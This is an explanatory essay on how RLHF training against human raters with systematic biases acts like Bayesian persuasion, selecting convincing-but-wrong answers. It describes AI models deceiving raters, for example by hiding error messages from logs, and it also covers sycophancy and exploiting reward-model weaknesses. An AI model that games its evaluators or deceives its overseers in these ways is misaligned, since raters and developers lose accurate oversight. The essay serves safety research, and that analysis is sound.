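# Optimizing AI outputs against evaluators with systematic cognitive biases

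## Training on human ratings and the standard model of persuasion

Companies train AI models partly on the judgments of people called raters, who read a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more common. Raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an output, and like other people they make systematic errors in judging evidence. They hold on to first impressions, overestimate the support for familiar opinions, and overlook details they aren't focusing on. When such errors consistently run in the same direction, a model can gain approval by shifting its outputs towards the errors and away from the truth.

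Machine-learning researchers have described how ratings become a training target, and economists have a theory of how an informed party persuades a decision-maker. The economists first assumed that the decision-maker handles evidence perfectly, and their results for that case are the baseline for measuring the effect of a bias.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward actions more likely. For most of what people want from an AI model, nobody can write a rule that computes the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned the rule from people instead. Their raters watched pairs of short video clips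 of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they liked better. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a person can recognise at once but would struggle to specify in code.

Language models have the same difficulty. They first learn to continue text from the internet, and a good continuation is often a poor answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, which was given a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dates that resembled a tax form, and a note on the Gregorian calendar.

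In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 or so prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons of one output with another. The researchers used the comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, as a prediction of what a rater would prefer.
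3. The language model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with high scores.

The reward model replaces the human raters in the third step, so a few tens of thousands of rankings can guide a much larger amount of training.

The link between the raters' choices and the scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

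probability that the rater prefers A to B = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The chance that a rater picks one output over another depends only on the gap between the outputs' scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If the gap is 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Researchers fit a reward model by adjusting it to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' actual choices.

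*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions about the rater that underlie the formula. Each output has a fixed value for the rater. When the rater compares two outputs, a random disturbance is added to each value independently, and the rater picks the output with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Error in this model is noise with no consistent direction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however clear the case, but this extra error has no direction either. The formula has no separate term for an error that always leans one way, so such an error becomes part of the score r.

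The scores combine the judgments of raters who often disagree. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted about 70% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72% for the raters whose data they were trained on.

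In the third step, developers do not simply push for the highest score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, explain why: the reward model is imperfect, and a language model under unrestrained pressure may drift far from its starting behaviour and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without becoming any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. Training aims to maximise

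average reward − (1/k) × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero if the model still gives every answer with its original probability, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that it used to give rarely. The number k is the optimization strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs. The problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give in an equivalent form:

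new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". If a model starts out giving two answers equally often and the reward of the first is higher by 1, it ends up giving the first answer 73% of the time with k = 1, 88% with k = 2, and more than 99% with k = 5. The formula multiplies the model's original odds between two answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. A real model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute the solution directly, so training algorithms only approximate it.

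Raters' approval of an answer is distinct from its correctness at every stage of this process. Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data that the answer a rater chooses is often incorrect, just better than the alternatives shown. The OpenAI contractors who ranked outputs for training put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The training still worked well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). Training on approval can thus make a model more truthful, to the extent that raters notice and dislike falsehoods.

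Training methods have multiplied since then. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Developers now reward correctness directly where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. RLHF remains the main method for qualities that no program can check. Professional raters and AI judges both produce comparisons for the most popular models, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public.

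### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

Economists have a model for a situation much like the rater's, in which one party controls the information and another makes the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that a sender, who chooses what information to give, can change a receiver's action, often by a lot, even when the receiver makes no errors of reasoning and knows that the sender is trying to influence her.

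The receiver has to act without knowing the state of the world, for example whether a defendant is guilty. Sender and receiver start from the same prior, the probability they give to each state before any message arrives. In Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender first picks a signalling scheme, a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver sees this scheme. Chance then settles the state, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver reads it, updates her belief and takes the action that is best for her given that belief. Her updated belief, the Bayesian posterior, is the prior corrected by Bayes' rule for how likely the message was in each state.

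In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which experts to call, and must report the results, whatever they are. By choosing the investigation well, the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows what the investigation was for.

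The same numbers can describe a rater judging a model's answers. Suppose that 30% of the answers are right and 70% are wrong. The rater cannot directly see which are right, and approves an answer when at least 50% confident that it is. The model earns a reward only for approvals. The message is how an answer looks, either convincing or flawed. The signalling scheme is the model's policy, which determines how often right answers and wrong answers look convincing. We assume that right answers always look convincing, since making them look flawed would only lose the model approvals. The model then only has to choose how many wrong answers look convincing. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

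| Wrong answers that look convincing (of 70) | Rater's belief in a convincing answer | Approvals | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | 67% | 45 | 15 | 85 |
| 30 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 43% | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 70 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The first row is the honest policy, which reveals everything and wins approval for the 30 right answers. In the third row, 30 of the 70 wrong answers, or three sevenths, look just like the right ones. The rater sees 60 convincing answers, correctly works out that half are right, and approves them all. Thirty of these are false approvals, meaning approvals of wrong answers. With any more deception, the rater rejects everything. For example, if 40 wrong answers look convincing, the rater knows that a convincing answer is right only 43% of the time.

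The rater reasons correctly throughout the table. Each belief in the second column is exactly the share of convincing answers that are right. The model gains because the rater would reject an answer with a 30% chance of being right anyway, so the model loses nothing when an answer looks flawed and the rater's belief falls to zero. The further the scheme lowers the rater's belief in the 40 flawed-looking answers, the more it can raise the rater's belief in the other 60.

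### Concavification

Bayes' rule requires the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, to average to the prior. In the third row of the table, the belief is 50% for 60 answers in 100 and zero for the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint on a sender, since for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signalling scheme produces it. A sender can therefore choose a spread of beliefs directly, without considering messages.

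Write v(q) for the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief q, and τ(q) for the probability that the scheme leads to that belief. The best that the sender can do from a prior p is

V(p) = max Σ τ(q) v(q), subject to Σ τ(q) q = p

The graph of V is like a string stretched tightly over the graph of v, bridging every dip. Its height at the prior is the sender's best payoff. Formally, V is the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v, and constructing it is called concavification. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the procedure in the 1960s, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on whether American negotiating behaviour might reveal the nature of the country's arsenal.

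For the rater, v(q) is 0 when the belief q is below 50% and 1 otherwise. The string runs straight from the origin to the top of this step and is flat afterwards, so V(p) = 2p up to p = 0.5. At p = 0.3, its height is 0.6. The best scheme produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping stretch, 0 and 0.5. Out of 100 answers, 60 must therefore look convincing and half of those must be wrong, so the scheme makes 30 of the 70 wrong answers look convincing.

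With two states and a yes-or-no decision, a Bayesian receiver's approval rate under the best scheme is the prior divided by the approval threshold, as long as the prior is below the threshold. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. Raising the receiver's belief above the threshold would win the same approval but use up more of the right answers, so under the best scheme the share of approved answers that are right equals the threshold. A rater who approves only at 90% confidence would approve a third of the answers, and one in ten of those would be wrong.

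Whether the sender can gain from persuasion depends on the shape of v. The sender does best to reveal nothing if v is concave, because the string then follows the graph everywhere, and to reveal everything if v is convex. If the rater scored each answer by the probability that it is right, and the model's reward was that score, the graph would be a straight line and every scheme would earn the same average, 0.3. The model in the running example gains from persuasion because v jumps at 50%, where a small change in the rater's belief turns a rejection into an approval.

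### How much the result depends on commitment

The standard model makes the strong assumption that the sender is committed to its scheme and cannot swap a message for a more favourable one after producing it. A prosecutor with a legal duty to disclose comes close to this, as does a school with a published grading policy. Training also resembles a sender's commitment, since a trained model applies one policy to a great many prompts, and the resemblance is close enough to examine in detail later.

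The assumption is less fragile than it looks, for two reasons. First, the theory does not require the sender to know which of its answers are right, which a language model may have no way to tell. Kamenica explains that one can redefine the state as the most informative evidence the sender can produce, and choosing a scheme then means choosing how much to blur that evidence. Second, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, including games where the sender cannot commit. So in the running example, a rater who updates by Bayes' rule and correctly understands the policy will approve no more than 60% of the time, whatever rules the model communicates under.

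The assumption that the rater knows the policy is harder to accept. The calculation requires the rater to know that three sevenths of wrong answers look convincing, and to notice if the share rises to four sevenths. A rater who assumed that every convincing answer was right would approve all 100 answers if they all looked convincing.

### The baseline for measuring a bias

Even a rater without biases can approve bad answers. In the running example, a perfect reasoner gives 30 false approvals in every 100 answers because the sender's interests conflict with the rater's and the sender controls the evidence. If a biased rater in the same position approved 75 answers out of 100, the bias would account for 15 of the approvals, because a perfect reasoner would approve 60. Counting from zero, or from the 30 approvals under the honest policy, would blame the bias for approvals that a perfect reasoner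 would also give.

The last column of the table, the number of correct verdicts, provides a second test. With no information, the rater would reject every answer and be correct 70 times out of 100. Under the best persuasive policy, the rater is also correct 70 times, rejecting 40 flawed answers and approving 30 correct ones and 30 flawed ones. The model gets twice as many approvals as under the honest policy, but the rater does no better or worse than with no information. In general, persuasion doesn't leave a Bayesian worse off than no information, because someone who interprets a message correctly can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow end their paper by noting that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be at work. In the running example, signs of this would be fewer than 70 correct verdicts or more than 60 approvals.

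*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists Kamenica and Gentzkow's model among the tools for working out how to use an AI system that may be trying to manipulate its overseers. It includes the model's sensitivity to bounded rationality and errors among the open problems. A receiver who departs from Bayes' rule can be easier or harder to persuade than a perfect reasoner, depending on the departure.

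## What makes a rater's error a systematic bias

The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. Some probably misread an answer, some had different tastes, and some may have had no view and chosen only because the task required a choice. A systematic bias, by contrast, is an error that leans the same way across cases and raters, so more ratings do not average it out. Raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other, so a bias can be present even in the comparisons on which the contractors agreed.

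Showing that a judgment is biased requires many judgments of the same kind, to establish that they lean in one direction, and a standard for the right judgment, to establish that the lean is an error.

### Averaging removes noise and leaves a shared bias

Suppose an answer deserves 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but its confident tone leads raters to score it 6 points too high on average. Each rater's score also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, from 20 points for one rater to 2 points for 100 and 0.2 points for 10,000, but the 6-point bias remains. With one rater, the noise is much larger than the bias. With 10,000, the average will be within a fraction of a point of 56, which is a precise measure of the raters' opinion but still 6 points more than the answer deserves.

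Adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of preferring the worse of two answers, a majority of 101 raters prefers the worse answer 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters prefers it 99.9% of the time.

Real raters fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a model of hiring panels, peer review and similar arrangements, separates noise, which changes from one occasion to the next, from bias, which a judge carries into every case. Some of the bias is common to all judges, and averaging doesn't touch it. The rest varies from judge to judge, but judges with the same training may still resemble each other. If the varying part has variance σ² and any two of k judges have a correlation of ρ, then

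variance of the panel's average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If ρ = 0, the variance of the panel's average bias falls towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, the variance can't fall below ρσ². Averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts the noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the result looks much more reliable, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

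A bias can survive even without correlation between raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of its illustrations, 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, regardless of the number of raters. If the two answers were otherwise equally preferred, the favoured one would be chosen 53% of the time, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly would score it 0.12 higher. Correlation instead makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about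 as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in AI judges. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer that most of 100 human annotators gave counted as correct. Across three datasets, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss. On one dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. In about half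 of these unanimous errors, the models reported a contradiction where the human majority did not, so their shared errors also had a direction. The study could not detect errors that most of the human annotators also made, because those answers counted as correct.

### Error and taste

Averaging ratings does not remove a taste that raters share, just as it does not remove a shared error. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model, many deliberately chosen to be borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had met more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These differences were small compared with the differences between requests, but they were not random, and Li and colleagues argue that they reflect differing values. A developer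 who hired only one of these groups would get a different average, and hiring more people from the same group would not change it back. The raters would not have made a mistake, so a developer who disliked the result would need to recruit different raters or give them different instructions.

Telling an error from a taste requires a standard. When an answer is factually right or wrong, the standard is ground truth. A bias in handling evidence is a gap between the rater's belief and the Bayesian posterior, and it shows up when one compares the rater's confidence with results over many answers. A false approval doesn't prove a bias, since even the perfect reasoner in the running example gives 30 of them. A rater who was 70% confident in the 60 convincing answers, instead of 50%, would approve the same answers but hold a belief 20 points too high.

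Much of what raters judge has no ground truth, and the usual standard is then what the rater would say on reflection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. It accordingly describes human biases as influences that sometimes lead people to decisions they would not endorse after deeper thought. Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, so researchers have to approximate it, for instance by giving raters more time, better tools or expert help.

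Consider a rater who tends to choose long answers. The DeepMind researchers list three possible explanations:

- The rater likes informative answers, which are often long, and the reward model learns to reward the length. The rater has made no error, and the fault arises in training.
- The rater likes long answers for their own sake. If this liking would survive a careful reading of both answers, it is a taste.
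- The rater is tired or can't judge the content, and falls back on the rule that longer is better. A rater who would drop the rule after reading properly has a bias.

The labels look the same in all three cases. Showing raters two answers with the same content but different lengths would test the first explanation, since a rater who values only information should have no preference. Asking the raters again after they have read both answers carefully would help separate the other two.

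A rater who prefers a kind answer to a correct one is harder to classify, because whether the choice is an error depends on what the developer asked. If the developer asked which answer is more accurate, choosing the kind one is an error. If the developer asked which answer the rater prefers, it matters whether the rater noticed the mistake. A rater who noticed it and still chose the kind answer, perhaps because the mistake was trivial and the user was grieving, may well stand by the choice on reflection. A rater who missed it because the tone was so pleasant would probably want to change the choice. Tone distorted the rater's judgment only in the second case, but both cases produce the same label, so a reward model learns the same thing from each.

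### Ratings with no opinion behind them

The standard of reflection assumes that the rater has a view to reflect on. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. If such answers were random, they would average out, but people with nothing else to go on often follow a cue, so their answers can lean the same way. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

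In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. To illustrate these, they searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI conversations, for people whose ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They found 44 cases and sorted them by hand.

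| Kind of response | What lies behind the rating | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the person answers because the task demands it | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
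| Measurement artifact | Inattention, or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not be settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings, and a person with a firm preference would seldom rate inconsistently, so the counts do not show that genuine preferences are rare. The sorting also relied on the researchers' own view of which topics people could plausibly have preferences about.

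Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency: whether a person gives similar ratings to the same item at different times, in different wordings and in different orders, and whether the person takes a coherent position across items that involve the same value. These tests can expose non-attitudes and constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't detect someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive". For the same reason, the tests miss many systematic biases, such as always picking the longer answer.

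Their test of wording shows that inconsistency can be noise or bias. They took pairs of requests from PluriHarms that, in their judgment, asked for the same thing in different words. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, including one who scored the versions 100 and 0. The averages were 80 and 65, so a 15-point effect of wording remained after averaging.

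Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changes the training data, flipping the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction and does not just add noise.

The flipped verdicts come from a simulation with panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, using only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts, and the 18.6% figure matches the two sets of changes added together. PluriHarms also contains many borderline requests, where the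 majority is slim and dropping any half of the raters could change some verdicts.

This analysis measures inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests, rather than by repeating a question. By this measure, someone who scores everything in a theme near 100 would look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect strict raters who use the top of the scale. It shows that the two groups tend to rate differently, but we can't tell which group is wrong without a standard for harm.

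Ghafouri and colleagues write that many comparisons, particularly between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably reflect stable preferences, so it would be too strong to conclude that all human feedback suffers from these problems. Someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They expect the problems to be greatest for unfamiliar questions and questions about values, and leave open whether dropping or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

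### Choice blindness

If people construct some preferences on the spot, they may not hold them firmly afterwards. Wu tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

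Wu recruited 50 people online for an ordinary preference-labelling task. Each person read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although that answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

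The written justifications suggest that people retained more than the 91% implies. Wu used AI models to identify which answer each justification referred to.

| What the person wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the substituted answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

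People adopted the substituted answer's content in about a fifth of cases and kept describing their real choice in a third. Wu also found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who let every swap pass but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In ordinary labelling, unlike in the experiment, nobody swaps the answers, and the developer records the original click. The study is good evidence that people can't reliably say what they chose or why, so a rater's explanation is a poor check on a label. It doesn't show that the clicks were wrong or that they leaned in any direction.

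AI judges have different problems from human ones. Wu had fifteen models, all older than today's leading ones, choose between answers and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Because the models could read their earlier reply, Wu repeated the test with only the choice in that reply. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak.

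In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran correctly, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. This error does have a direction, since the judgment moves towards whatever the person says.

### What random label flips can show

In the last experiment, Wu tested how much unreliable labels damage a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic, flipped a random share of the labels so that the rejected answer became the chosen one, and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. The average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer fell to half when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

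Flipping labels had little effect on the usual measure of a reward model's quality, which is how often it ranks a pair of answers as people did. For the smaller model, this accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as it chose from more answers.

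Where the errors fell mattered more than how many there were. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed its verdict on 40% of test pairs after the flips in close calls, compared with 23% after the flips in clear cases. This is worrying because raters are also likely to be least reliable on close calls.

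Even so, these experiments measure tolerance for noise and for errors in close calls, not the effect of errors that favour a particular kind of answer. Suppose that 100 raters compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and 60 choose the correct one. Flipping 30% of all labels at random moves votes in both directions and leaves the correct answer with 54 votes on average, still a majority. If a bias towards length instead changes the votes of 30% of the raters who would have chosen the short answer, votes move only towards the long one, and the correct answer loses with 42.

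| | Votes for the short correct answer | Votes for the long wrong answer | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% flipped at random | 54 | 46 | 30 |
| 30% of votes for the short answer switched to the long one | 42 | 58 | 18 |

Randomly flipped labels narrow the correct answer's lead, but on average they can't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels. A bias towards length can reverse it with fewer changes when the wrong answer is longer. A reward model trained on the biased labels would then score the wrong answer higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of that result. Showing that reward models tolerate a certain rate of random errors therefore doesn't show that they tolerate the same rate of errors that all favour length.

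However, random errors in the labels can increase the bias of a reward model trained on them. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped at random. The model relied more on length as the flips weakened the evidence of quality, even though the flips did not favour long answers.

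## How training on approval acts like a persuader and magnifies a bias

Training on approval resembles the sender in the persuasion model, who picks the signalling scheme that wins the most approval. The comparison helps show which of a receiver's protections a rater lacks. Training can also amplify a bias in the ratings, turning a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

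### The match between training and persuasion

| Persuasion model | Training on ratings | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Whether the model's answer is right | 30% right, 70% wrong |
| Signalling scheme | The trained model's policy | How often right and wrong answers look convincing |
| Message | The answer that the rater reads | Convincing or flawed |
| Receiver's action | The rater's verdict | Approval at 50% confidence or more |
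| Sender's payoff | The reward | 1 for approval, 0 otherwise |

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built this arrangement with two language models. The sender wrote a message about a disputed claim, and the receiver read it and chose a stance. They trained only the sender, using reinforcement learning. Its reward was its payoff from the receiver's stance minus the payoff it could expect with no message. After training, a sender with 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models, and its gains carried over to other receiver models.

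*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which some simulated receivers departed from Bayes' rule. Senders trained against a mixture of Bayesian and non-Bayesian receivers changed receivers' beliefs more on new cases than senders trained against Bayesian receivers alone. The receivers in both experiments were language models, so the results show that training can find persuasive policies, but not how well those policies would work on people.

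Economists usually take the sender's payoff as given. A judge, for example, cannot change what a prosecutor wants. AISI points out that a developer can change an AI system's payoff through training, in response to what the system has done. A developer who finds that the reward favours a bias can therefore subtract a penalty from the reward.

### Selection without an intention to deceive

Cheng and You's sender was given its payoffs in its prompt, but ordinary training on ratings needs no such instruction. Suppose the model has a right answer to 30% of prompts and always presents it convincingly. For the other 70% it has only wrong answers, and before training 10% of these look convincing, perhaps because they happen to have a confident tone or a plausible citation. The rater approves answers that look convincing and rejects the rest.

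The formula for the trained model multiplies the odds that a wrong answer looks convincing by exp(k). The share of wrong answers that look convincing rises from 10% to 45% at k = 2 and to 86% at k = 4. This happens because the model's answers varied before training and training made the approved ones more common, so the model does not have to plan it or represent the rater.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log. If the rater takes a log without errors as a good sign, a failed installation with a hidden error gets a better rating than one with a visible error, and training makes hiding errors more common.

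Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what happened, RLHF favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons. If this policy is worse than the best one available, it must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes raters overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. Their result holds when a given course of events always produces the same observations.

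### Raters who do not know the policy

In the running example, a Bayesian rater who knows the policy stops approving once more than 30 of the 70 wrong answers look convincing. At k = 2, about 32 of the trained model's wrong answers look convincing, which is over that limit. A rater who doesn't know the policy keeps approving, and at k = 4 approves 90 answers, 60 of them wrong. Such a rater is much easier to exploit, even with no other weakness. This ignorance is hard to avoid in the InstructGPT procedure, because raters judge one model's answers and training then uses their judgments to produce a different model.

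Lang and colleagues consider a rater who reasons perfectly and knows the policy, an assumption they call unrealistic. To this rater, the policy looks as good as it is. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, who gives an all-or-nothing verdict, this rater compares expected values, so a sender has nothing to gain.

Small reasoning errors do less damage if the rater knows the policy. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) study a receiver who knows the signalling scheme but may choose an action slightly worse than the best one. They show that such a receiver cannot give the sender much more than the standard payoff, under a condition that the prosecutor example meets. For example, a rater who approves at a true probability of 48% instead of 50% would approve at most 62.5% of answers instead of 60%.

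Raters could learn about the policy from experience if they found out which past answers were right. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025), the receiver doesn't know the sender's scheme but sees a random sample of past messages, each with its true state. A small sample can help her more than a large one. If exactly half of the messages meant to convince her are true, a small sample will often show less than half, and she will reject them, so the sender has to make its messages more reliable than the standard model requires. As the sample grows, the sender can return to messages just reliable enough to persuade, the point at which the judge in the prosecutor example gains nothing. Small samples can also reduce honesty, since a sender may use the same message for a rare state and a similar common one, even when both parties want the same thing.

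*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) also drops the sender's commitment and lets the receiver learn over many rounds. If her learning rule ensures that she could not have done much better by replacing one action with another every time she used it, the sender's average payoff cannot rise much above the standard one. But other rules favour the action with the best record so far, and a sender who changes strategy over time can sometimes do significantly better against these. All these results require feedback about the truth, which many raters never get.

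Knowing that a source may be biased only partly protects people from it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule while talking to a chatbot. In each of 100 rounds, the user states a view on a yes-or-no question and the bot reports a piece of evidence. Some replies are impartial. The rest are sycophantic, meaning the bot reports whatever best supports the view the user just stated. The bot is not designed to convince the user of either answer. Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

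When every reply was sycophantic, users who assumed the bot was impartial were misled half the time. Users who knew the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how often, were misled far less. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, these informed users were still misled more often than by an impartial bot. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. A bot that could only select among true facts misled them more than one that could make facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

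### The reward model between the rater and the policy

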